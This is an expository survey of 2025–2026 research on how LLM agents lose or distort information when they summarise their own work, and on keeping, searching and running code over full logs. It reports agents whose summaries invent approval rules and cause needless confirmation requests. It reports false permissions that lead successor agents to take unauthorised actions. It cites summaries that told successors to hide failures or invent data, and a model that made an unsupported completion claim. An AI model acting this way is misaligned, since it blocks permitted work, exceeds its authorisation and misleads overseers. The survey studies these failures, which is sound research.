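Strictly speaking, only leaving out and over-generalising are losses by compression. In both, the note drops a distinction that the record contains. Someone who reads "Never update the date library" can't tell whether every update failed or only one. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the belief that an agent forms from a summary as a mixture over all the histories that could have produced the summary. An ideal reader would keep all those histories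 in mind, but real agents may well take the rule at face value. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this happens when one agent passes work to another. The first agent may have several plausible hypotheses, but it has to hand over a single answer, which the next agent treats as settled.

A summary can omit facts even when it has room for them. In one case that Lin and colleagues traced through a real software project, a model revised its memory to help with research planning and dropped facts it needed for a report. When the researchers put the missing paragraph back, the memory still fitted within its 8-kilobyte limit, and the agent could answer questions about both the planning and the report.

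A note can be false without losing information, because mutual information does not depend on truth. A log that always swapped "passed" and "failed" would carry as much information as a correct one, and a reader who knew about the swap could recover all of it. But the log would mislead a reader who trusted it. Tests can also miss this kind of error. In another of Lin and colleagues' cases, a model rewrote its memory and added, without evidence, that an earlier revision was complete. The revision happened to be complete, so the unsupported claim raised the model's score.

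When an agent can't find a note, the information is still in storage, so a good index can help a lot even if it contains none of the answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that has time to open only one of four records, one of which holds the answer to a yes-or-no question. If it opens a record at random and guesses when it has the wrong one, it will be wrong 3/8 of the time. If it has kept the address of the right record, it will never be wrong, although the address by itself has zero mutual information with the answer. Wang likewise notes that an index loses nothing as long as it doesn't replace the records. Failures to find information are common in practice. When a memory that looked up passages by similarity gave wrong answers about long conversations, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* traced 85% of the errors to evidence that the search had missed or buried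 among other material.

When a note is missing a fact, it is hard to tell whether the writer left it out or never understood it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules to separate these cases. A designer can state each game's rules within 300 characters, and the agents' notes have the same limit, so a missing rule can't be due to lack of room. Liu grades every rule in a note as right, wrong or absent. Some agents see only the previous note and one round of play, while others see the record of every earlier round. If the second group writes better notes of the same length, the first group's notes were limited by a lack of evidence rather than a lack of space.

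Failing to work out a rule can overlap with leaving information out. An agent that fails to work out a rule may also discard the clues that would have let a later agent do so.

### Why less information can be more useful

The data-processing inequality applies to ideal readers, who can extract everything a text contains, however long or obscure it is, but real readers can't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's sense, these contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted versions, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Anyone else learns almost nothing from the messages until they are decrypted.

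Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of methods that the reader is able to use. The usable information in a text is the amount by which it improves the best prediction that any method in V can make. If X is the encrypted text, t(X) the decrypted text and Y the plans, then for a reader who can't break the code

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Processing has increased the usable information. Shannon's inequality still holds because it concerns the information available to a reader with no limits.

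A model can fail to use information that a long log contains. Guo and Guo tested how well Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, could tell permitted requests from forbidden ones. With the full log, it rated a permitted request above a forbidden one 85% of the time after 8 events but only 53% of the time after 256, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers instead gave it only the current state, which they had computed from the same log and which contained no extra information, it did so 95% to 99% of the time at every length.

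A limited model can help produce such a summary if it reads the log in small pieces. The same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly when shown one line at a time. When ordinary code used these interpretations to keep the state up to date, the model answered 80% of the questions correctly after 256 events, but it did no better than chance when it used a ledger it had rewritten itself.

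How much a summary helps depends on the model reading it. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, still got 95% right from the full log after 256 events. After 1,024 events, it got 87% right from the log and 99% from the state, which used about a twentieth of the tokens.

Some researchers have used the data-processing inequality to argue that one agent with the whole record should do better than a series of agents that pass summaries along. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, reply that this assumes the single agent uses its context perfectly. In their model, a long context makes every step less reliable, while a handoff does harm only once. A fresh start helps when it avoids more harm than the handoff causes.

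They illustrate this with an agent that checks a list of transactions, using made-up but plausible numbers. Each handoff has about a 2% chance of spoiling the task. By the twelfth transaction, an agent with everything in its context has about a 3% chance of getting that step wrong, compared with 1% for an agent starting from a summary. That difference offsets the risk of the handoff in a single step. In a real test, Anchan and Sen measured the harm from both handoffs and long contexts, and predicted that agents working in turns of five transactions would do better on lists longer than about ten. They did so at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but nobody tested lengths close to ten.

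Giving the model the record along with the summary can make its results worse. Guo and Guo found that when the model saw the raw log next to the current state, its results were closer to the poor ones it got with the log alone. An agent can avoid this by keeping the record on disk and opening it only when the summary doesn't contain the answer.

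## What experiments find when agents summarise their own work

To measure how much information agents lose when they write notes, several research teams have built artificial tasks with known rules, facts or permissions that they can compare with the agents' notes. Agents lose much more when they summarise an earlier summary than when they summarise the original experience.

### Eight players and a 300-character note

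In Liu's text-based games, a round ends when the player reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a hidden rule, and the score is the number of marks reached, from zero to five. One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which show how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation, and the second completes it only if the dials match and the player has made one further move first. The player has to work all of this out. Layouts and starting values change every round, so only the rules carry over.

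Liu compares four ways of carrying experience through eight rounds. In the first, the ordinary handoff, eight agents play one round each, and each writes a 300-character note based on the previous note and its own round. In the second, the agent writing the note can also read the record of every earlier round, but the next agent still gets only the 300-character note. In the third, each new agent gets the whole record and there are no notes. In the fourth, a single agent plays all eight rounds and keeps everything in its context.

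The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in rounds five to eight, on the ten games where it lost most in the ordinary handoff.

| What the player has | What the writer of the note saw | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every round so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | (no note) | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round | (no note) | 4.24 |

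With the ordinary handoff, agents score 2.59 marks lower than a single agent that remembers everything. Showing the note-writer the full record recovers 1.82 of those marks, or 70%, although the notes are no longer than before. A fresh agent given the record itself does as well as one that played every round, so changing players does not in itself lower the score.

For GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the study, writing from the record recovers 82% of the loss on its ten worst games. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra it recovers only 40%, probably because that model is also worse at summarising a full record. Liu picked these games because the loss was large, which tends to exaggerate it. Over all 56 games, the ordinary handoff lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 0.64 marks, and writing from the record recovered 0.39 of them (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64). So most of the loss seems to come from summarising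 summaries, at least for the stronger models, but writing from the record doesn't recover all of it.

Liu tested six models, five from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. In the ordinary handoff, each model lost between 19% and 48% of what it gained from experience when it could remember all of that experience. For four of the six, the eighth player in the chain did about as well as a single agent did in its fourth round.

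When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note in the chain did too 89% of the time, but when a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. The model lost almost no marks on games it could work out within two rounds, and about one mark on games that took it more than four rounds or that it never solved. If a rule takes several rounds to see, the early players don't know which of their observations matter, so they leave them out, and the later players have no earlier observations to compare with their own.

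This looks a lot like Patel's line of saxophone students, but here the lesson can be put into words. When the games' designer wrote the 300-character note, every model scored at least 4.6 marks. The agents' own notes fell short because the agents had not worked out the rules.

Liu also tried requiring the writer to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57, no improvement on 1.65. Longer notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, perhaps because they had room for unexplained observations as well as conclusions. Increasing the length to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

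The games are tiny compared with real work, and the record of eight rounds fits easily into a context window. Liu does not claim that the loss would be as large in software engineering, and the study cannot show what would happen after six months, when the record would be too long for any writer to read at once.

### Playbooks that collapse

Liu's notes had a fixed limit, but a model can throw away most of its notes even when it has plenty of room. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent kept a playbook, a growing document of rules and advice drawn from earlier tasks, and a model rewrote the whole document after every task.

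| | Length of playbook (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 0 | 63.7% |
| After step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| After step 61 | 122 | 57.1% |

A single rewrite cut the playbook to 122 tokens, less than a hundredth of its previous length. The researchers call this context collapse, an abrupt loss of detail when a model rewrites all its accumulated notes into a much shorter text. Lost information can explain why accuracy fell, but not why it fell below the score with no playbook. If that difference is more than chance, the remaining text was misleading the agent.

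The same researchers describe a milder tendency they call brevity bias, in which methods that repeatedly improve a prompt drift towards short, generic instructions. In their example, taken from earlier work on prompts for software testing, the process kept producing nearly the same sentence: "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". This advice is correct, but it takes up space and adds nothing for a model that can already write tests.

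The paper's evidence for context collapse is one run of one method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, apparently with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, so it shows that collapse can happen but not how often. The researchers also had a reason to look for a dramatic failure, because they were introducing a competing method that makes small additions instead of rewriting everything.

### A memory that helps and then harms

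A slower decline seems to be more common. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in which a model writes lessons from its experience and keeps revising them. Its clearest experiment uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

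GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions one at a time, and it updated its lessons after each. After ten passes through the puzzles, with the lessons in its context, it could solve only 10 of the same 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. (The paper's abstract says that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the results put the failure rate at about 47%.)

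The perfect starting score exaggerates the fall, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model happened to solve. When they also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles, the model averaged 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. The fall of about 17 points between the first and tenth passes is the fairest measure of the effect of the extra rewriting.

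In most of the other experiments, memory helped at first and then did harm. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, GPT-5.4-mini's score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the experiment ended at 100 updates. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same model succeeded 64% of the time with a memory built from 8 examples but 20% of the time with one built from 128, which was no better than with no memory.

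Stronger models showed a similar pattern when they managed their own memory on the ARC-AGI puzzles and were free to inspect, revise and delete anything in it:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best score is expected, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting score, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished ten points below their scores with no memory.

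The content of the lessons explains more than the length of the context does, and length does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points. But models merged lessons from different kinds of task, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In WebShop, the success rate rose when the researchers deleted a single stored procedure that had led the agent to click "Next" repeatedly when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Lessons drawn from only one kind of puzzle worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations, so the model had memorised without generalising.

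Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the updating does the damage, by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it wrote new lessons. After 400 steps, its accuracy was:

- 43.2% when it could rewrite old lessons freely
- 50.0% when it could see the old lessons but only add new ones
- 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them
- 70.0% when it could only add lessons and could not see the old ones while writing

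Letting the model see its old lessons while it writes seems to do more damage than letting it rewrite them, though the researchers conclude that rewriting is the most damaging step. In their own results, allowing only additions gained about 7 points, and also hiding the old lessons gained another 20. A model that reads its earlier mistakes before it writes will probably build on them, even if it leaves the old text alone.

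Many of these experiments forced the model to update its memory after every puzzle or batch, and they put every lesson into the context at test time. An agent that wrote notes only when it had learned something, and loaded only the relevant ones, might well do better.

### Fifty sessions with the same user

Liu's agents and the puzzle solvers had to work out what to write, whereas keeping a plainly stated fact should be easier. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested this with simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. The user mentions facts, such as a library membership number, during the first eight sessions. The conversations continue up to session 50, when they total about 122,000 tokens and contain many similar facts about other people.

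The researchers compared ten memory systems, and in three of them a model writes a text that goes into the context whole. With the notebook, the model adds, changes or deletes individual notes after each session. With repeated rewriting, it turns the old memory and the latest session into a new memory. Consolidation keeps the latest session word for word and folds everything older into a summary. This is the share of the early facts that had disappeared from each memory by session 50:

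| Model | Notebook | Repeated rewriting | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 56% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 60% | 88% |

A good model can evidently keep a notebook for 50 sessions. GPT-6 Luna answered 87% of questions about the early facts correctly from its notebook, compared with 94% when it had every conversation in its context and 2% when it used the consolidated memory. In both families, the newer model did better with the notebook, but Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more than the older Haiku 4.5 when it had to rewrite or consolidate its notes.

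However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the harness limited the rewritten and consolidated summaries to 2% of the length of the conversations they replaced, and Zhu and colleagues describe no such limit for the notebook. Some of the difference must therefore come from how much space each method was allowed.

One example is the user's favourite cosmetics brand, which the user mentions only in session 4. GPT-6 Luna kept the brand through 26 sessions of rewriting, but it moved from the middle of the summary towards the end as the text grew. Between sessions 31 and 35 every rewrite was too long, so the harness cut off the end. This removed the brand even though the model had included it.

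GPT-4o mini also lost the user's favourite brand from its notebook, but in a different way. It recorded the brand as a "store", and by session 12 it was giving a neighbour's favourite brand when asked for the user's. After session 24, it deleted 86 notes in one update and kept 5, much like the AppWorld collapse, even though this notebook was designed for small edits. By the end, it was confidently answering with the brand that the user's old roommate liked.

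Supporters of written notes expect each new model to take over the previous model's notes. Zhu and colleagues tested this by switching models at session 30. When GPT-6 Luna took over GPT-4o mini's notebook, about 21 percentage points more of the stored facts survived to session 50 than if GPT-4o mini had continued. When GPT-4o mini took over GPT-6 Luna's, 18 points fewer survived than if GPT-6 Luna had continued. A better model can therefore reduce further losses, but it can't recover facts the old model has already deleted.

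All the conversations were synthetic, and the models were small or cheap. The test also covers only facts that the user states outright, so a good score doesn't mean that a notebook can hold what an experienced employee has worked out.

### Rules that nobody made

A summary can also contain things that never happened. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open-weight models tasks in record-keeping, reporting and programming, and a list of actions that were allowed, forbidden or required approval. Partway through each task, the harness compacted the history. A successor, usually a fresh copy of the same model, then continued with only the system prompt and the first agent's summary.

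Some summaries contained invented restrictions. In a set of new tasks, two AI readers found them in 13 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B (1.2%) and 26 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b (2.4%). Invented permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates could well be higher, because the AI readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and two human readers found more cases than the AI readers did in a small sample.

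In one task, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary recorded the approval, with a condition attached, but not the withdrawal. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with harmless filler and ran the successor four more times from the same point, it never renamed the folder.

Across two such sets of runs, successors took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries and in 7 of 120 with the false permissions removed. Removing other sentences instead barely changed the number (25 of 120), and successors with the full history never took an unauthorised action. But Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and every improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four task templates. In a later set, the number fell from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, which could be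 chance.

False restrictions had a less certain effect. In Chu's pre-planned test, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 with the restrictions removed, but the difference is not statistically significant. The effect was larger in a follow-up, where requests fell from 121 to 106 of 156 runs, but most of it came from Qwen3-8B. In many of these cases, the agent had earlier asked to publish to the wrong place and been refused, and the summary recorded the refusal as a general rule requiring approval. With that rule deleted, the successor still didn't know the right place. When Chu wrote the correct permission into the summary, successors asked for confirmation in 43 of 148 runs in the planned test.

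Many of the mistakes began before the agent wrote its summary. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had already raised the possibility during its work that the action might need approval. The harness's system prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval", which had evidently encouraged many of the false rules. When Chu replaced it with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval, false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on separate tasks. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

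These models have between 8 and 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current ones. The successor models in Chu's study also never saw the user's original request, which probably made them rely more on the summary. But larger models have problems too. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries, written during training, that contained instructions for the successor to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

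### Writing from the record

A harness can reduce these losses by changing what the model reads when it writes. Many harnesses keep a running summary and fold each new batch of events into it, so every version after the first is a summary of a summary. Liu recommends storing the full log and showing it to the model each time it writes a new summary. The puzzle experiment, in which GPT-5.4 did much better when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, supports this advice. If the coding agent revises its date library note in the spring, it should first reread Monday's log, which still contains the compiler requirement.

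If a model keeps rereading its whole record, the amount it has to read grows quickly. Fifty sessions of about 2,440 tokens each, as in Zhu and colleagues' conversations, come to 122,000 tokens. Rereading the whole record after every session would mean reading about 3.1 million tokens, compared with 366,000 if the model reread it after every tenth session.

An agent could also write each note from a single session and never revise it. A similar arrangement scored 70.0% on the puzzles, compared with 43.2% for free rewriting. But an agent that looks at one session at a time will miss any rule that becomes clear only across several sessions, and those are the rules that Liu's chains of players failed to pass on. It may therefore be best to add notes after each session and occasionally go back to the full record, though none of these studies tested that schedule.

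Writing summaries from the full record would not have prevented the false permissions in Chu's study, because those agents already had the whole history in their context when they wrote. Short notes also still lowered scores when they were written from the full record. On the games where Liu's models lost most, players with such a note scored 0.7 to 0.9 marks less than players who could read the record itself.

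## Keeping the full record instead of a summary

Liu's players did better with the full record than with notes from another agent, so an obvious response to lossy summaries is to stop summarising. An agent could put its whole history into the context window, or leave the log on disk and look things up when it needs them. Storing the text costs almost nothing, but getting the right part of it into the model's context at an acceptable price is much harder.

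### How much experience fits in the window

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how much of an agent's working life a context window could hold. Suppose the harness records the screen twice a second and each screenshot takes 250 tokens. A window of 1 million tokens then lasts

1,000,000 / (250 × 2) = 2,000 seconds

or about half an hour. Ten million tokens would hold nearly six hours of computer work, and 10 billion about eight months. (These are months of continuous recording, day and night. At eight hours a day, 10 billion tokens would cover almost 700 working days.)

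Text takes up far less room. Epoch AI imagines a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, which adds 45,000 words, or about 60,000 tokens. Rounding up to 100,000 tokens a day gives roughly 35 million a year. This estimate is more relevant to a coding agent, because its commands, results and reasoning are already text. Jobs that depend on seeing the screen fall somewhere in between. Few screens change twice a second, and at one screenshot every ten seconds a million tokens would cover 11 hours, although a harness that drops frames is already discarding part of the record.

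Even a year of text is far more than current models usually process at once. Epoch AI's 2025 example of a long context window was that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which held a million tokens. A year of text would fill it 35 times. Windows had been growing about thirtyfold a year, and at that rate they would have been almost long enough for a year of text by late 2026. But researchers testing agents in 2026 still worked mostly with prompts of under a million tokens. The longest prompt in the puzzle experiments on faulty memories, for example, had about 790,000.

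Keeping the full record is also expensive. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports an average cost of 14 cents for GPT-5 to answer one question about a text of 131,000 tokens. At that rate, reading a year of text once costs about $37. An agent that takes 100 steps to finish a task reads its context 100 times, so the task would cost about $3,700. Providers charge less for text they have just processed, but even at a tenth of the price the task would cost about $370. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run.

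### Why a model may not use what fits

How much text a model can use depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 could find a single phrase in a very long text with little trouble. On OOLONG, where it had to classify nearly every entry in a list and then combine the results, it scored 44% with 131,000 tokens. On OOLONG-Pairs, where it had to find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition, it scored 0.1% with only 32,000 tokens. An agent looking up last month's test command needs only the first ability, but working out what its last fifty failed builds had in common is closer to OOLONG.

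Irrelevant text can also make a model get easy questions wrong. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, 500 questions about long chat histories. It answered 22% correctly with the history in its context (about 96,000 tokens per question) and 78% when search software picked out ten messages for it (about 1,800 tokens). The researchers cut the oldest part of any history longer than 100,000 tokens, which must explain some of the failures but probably not the whole 56-point gap.

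The best models of 2026 do much better. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 92% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90% on a 128,000-token version of OOLONG. The models worked in Claude Code and Codex, where they can run programs, so these scores don't show how well they would do by reading alone. In the same harnesses, they scored only 0.18 and 0.23 out of 1 on a test of following long sets of instructions.

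Padding the prompt made little difference in the puzzle experiments, but padding is fairly easy to ignore. An agent's own log is harder to ignore because it is full of text that looks relevant, such as six earlier versions of the file it is editing. The log also contains every mistake. Monday's log of the failing build, for example, includes two fixes that didn't work and the agent's reasons for expecting them to. Epoch AI notes that models give too much weight to their earlier errors in a long conversation, so users often start a new one. On Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business, some models behave erratically and lose large sums well before their context windows are full.

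Old facts cause similar trouble when they stay in the record next to the new ones. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

### Compaction with an archive

A harness can shorten the context without destroying the record. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes how OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent, does this. Command output and file contents often take up 70% to 80% of a coding agent's context, so OPENDEV removes those first, in stages that depend on how full the window is:

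- At 70%, it only logs a warning.
- At 80%, it moves older outputs to files and leaves a pointer of about 15 tokens in place of each.
- At 85%, it deletes outputs that are well out of date.
- At 90%, it keeps only the most recent outputs in full.
- At 99%, it saves the whole conversation to a file. A model then summarises the middle part, while the latest messages stay word for word.

The summary includes a list of the files the agent has touched, the location of the archive, and an instruction to read the archive if details are missing. If Monday's session had run long, the summary might have left out the compiler requirement, but the agent could still have found it in the build output.

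The 85% stage throws text away, so Bui's description of this method as "effectively non-lossy" is too generous. The text that OPENDEV does save remains available, but the agent has to realise that it needs it. Bui reports that the stages cut the peak space taken up by outputs by about 54%, which is often enough to avoid a full summary in sessions of 30 turns. This saving is useful, but it doesn't show whether the agent retrieves the text it needs, since an agent that never opened its archive would save just as much space.

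### Searching the log

In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested whether agents actually use an archive. Their system, GrepMem, writes every message and result to a plain text file. After compaction, the model can search this file with grep, a standard tool that finds lines matching a pattern. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work this way within a window of about 33,000 tokens. They also trained a copy that had only the summaries.

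| Task | Summaries only | Summaries and log search |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling exact values | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| Finding and counting log entries | 6.6% | 95.3% |
| Researching three questions in one session | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Answering questions about another agent's work | 45.2% | 46.1% |

In the first two tasks, the model reads up to 968,000 tokens of records before it sees the questions. No short summary could hold every value, so log search does much better. In the last task, many questions are about what caused something or how a situation changed. Summaries usually keep that kind of information, and log search makes almost no difference.

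The research result is weaker than it looks. Before training, the model scored 45.2% on that task with summaries alone and 40.9% with log search. Training raised the log-search score and lowered the summary score, so much of the nearly nine-point gap comes from a training method that didn't suit the summaries. The two recall results are stronger, because the untrained model already scored 94% and 75% with log search.

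Zhou and colleagues compared plain search of the raw history with six specialised memory systems, which use a model to turn conversations into facts, summaries or linked notes. On the 500 questions about chat histories, the best memory system scored 64% and plain search scored 78%. On a second benchmark, the scores were 54% and 56%. The choice of search software mattered as much as the choice of memory system. With an older search model, plain search scored only 63% on the first benchmark, so a developer who compared a new memory system with that weaker version could have concluded that the memory helped.

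Several other studies agree:

- He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, ran 11 memory systems on three benchmarks with three models. In 90 of the 99 combinations, the memory system did worse than plain search.
- Luo (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, found that plain search came first in six of seven settings, by between 0.1 and 5.5 points. Models also did worse with complete access to the rewritten memories than with the original evidence, so some of the loss happened before any search.
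- *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compares eight memory systems with an agent that manages its own plain text files. The agent had the best overall ranking across five kinds of task. Since it chose what to store, this is evidence for simple tools more than for keeping everything.

The most ambitious claim comes from Kumar (2026) at the company Hatchery. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* reports that an agent that could search and run database queries over its own event log matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks. Results improved with stronger models, for which "dreaming" (reorganising notes between sessions) added nothing beyond the log. Kumar's explanation is that searching a log delays compression until the agent knows the question, which is the advantage Lin and colleagues calculated.

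Hatchery ran this test itself, and Kumar uses it to argue for a memory design built around an event log. The university studies support the main claim, at least for questions about past conversations. They provide less evidence about agents at work, because most of these benchmarks measure whether a model recalls something rather than whether it does a job better.

In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports that letting agents search their old sessions gave his company "zero performance benefit" on real software tasks, as long as the agents had other sources of context. He had expected a benefit, and the company had built a product around the idea. This may be because the code, tests and change history of a software project already provide a record of past work. If so, logs could be more valuable in jobs that leave fewer records.

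### Running code over the log

A search returns only a few passages, so it doesn't help when the answer depends on the whole text. Zhang and colleagues designed recursive language models for such cases. The harness stores the long text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only its length and opening. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, split it up, and call a fresh copy of a model on each piece. The program collects the answers in other variables and combines them. The first model receives only short extracts of what the program prints, so the full text never enters its context.

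For example, an agent with a thousand build logs could write a loop that prompts a model with each log and the question "What caused this failure?", then count the answers with ordinary code.

The following table shows some of the results for GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini answering the smaller calls. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Codebase questions (up to 4.2M tokens) | Research in 1,000 documents (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) |
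|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

To save money, the researchers had the much weaker GPT-5-nano write the summaries for compaction, so the compaction row probably understates what the method can do. An ordinary coding agent did as well as the recursive models on the codebase and document tasks once the text was in a file. Recursion made a large difference only on OOLONG-Pairs, where the model has to compare everything with everything else.

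Recursion can also make results worse. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang (2026) repeated parts of the experiment with two other models and 20 questions per test. Kimi K2 scored 87% on OOLONG when it read the text directly and 60% with one level of recursion. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42%, but much of that gain may have nothing to do with reading. Wang notes that in an early run that scored zero, the model had found the answers but given them in the wrong format. When DeepSeek had to find a single phrase, recursion lowered its score from 100% to 85% and increased the time from 4 seconds to 89. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few questions, but the slowdown is large enough that it is probably real.

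Zhang and colleagues applied their design to documents and lists. Prime Agent, an open-source harness from August 2026, applies it to the agent's own log. When Prime Agent compacts a conversation, it keeps the original events on disk, and the model can write code to go through them. It also lets agents revise their stored instructions and skills. On the 128,000-token version of OOLONG, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 70% in Prime Agent and 42% in a simpler harness. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within four points of their results in Claude Code and Codex. The harnesses differ in many ways, and Karten and colleagues give no margins of error, so we cannot tell from these results how much the saved log contributes.

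### Past successes as examples

An agent can use its record as a source of examples as well as facts. In the essay-writing case, Patel's model improved when it was given a paragraph he had rewritten, and an agent's own successful attempts can help in the same way.

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. The agent started with between 4 and 18 human examples. Whenever the agent solved a practice task, the harness stored the whole attempt, including the plan, the reasoning and every action, without summarising it. On later tasks, the harness showed the agent the 6 or 10 most similar attempts before each decision. The researchers then measured success on new tasks of the same kind.

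| Benchmark | Human examples only | With its own successes | After selecting the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 73% | 89% | 93% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Wordcraft (combining elements into new ones) | 55% | 64% | 69% |

On ALFWorld, the stored attempts helped about as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the human examples. So a raw record of past attempts can improve a frozen model, even on new tasks, though only within the same small environment.

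The gains also levelled off quickly. The agent reached 84% on ALFWorld after 100 practice tasks, and another 3,400 added only five points. Patel's argument predicts a plateau like this. Sarukkai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that each new example gets used less often as the collection grows. Their model dates from 2024, and with a stronger one the gains might level off earlier or later.

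Some of the successful attempts made later ones worse, because the agent had succeeded in spite of a bad decision and then copied it. To find these, the researchers scored each stored attempt by what happened when the agent used it:

Q = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is how many times the agent consulted the attempt during that task. If the agent consulted an attempt three times during a successful task and once during a failed one, the attempt would score 3/4. The last column of the table comes from combining this score with a second method, which copies the best collections of examples and drops the worst.

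All of this depends on knowing which attempts worked. The games and databases report success automatically, but an agent that drafts a contract may never find out whether it succeeded. The harness also discarded every failed attempt, because it is hard to tell which steps caused the failure. A collection of successes would include Monday's two failed fixes only because that session ended well, whereas a complete log would include them either way.

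### What search leaves unsolved

Searching a log can take very little time. Zhou and colleagues' plain search took about a second per question and needed no preparation, while the memory systems took between 6 minutes and 3.6 hours to process each chat history on the first benchmark. Searching takes more work when one search isn't enough. On the questions about another agent's work, GrepMem searched about 19 times per log and used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries alone, for a gain of less than one point. An agent also has to repeat the work each time it needs the answer. If it takes 20,000 tokens to work out from the log why version 4.2 fails, an agent that needs to know every day will use 20,000 tokens a day, whereas a note with the answer might take 50.

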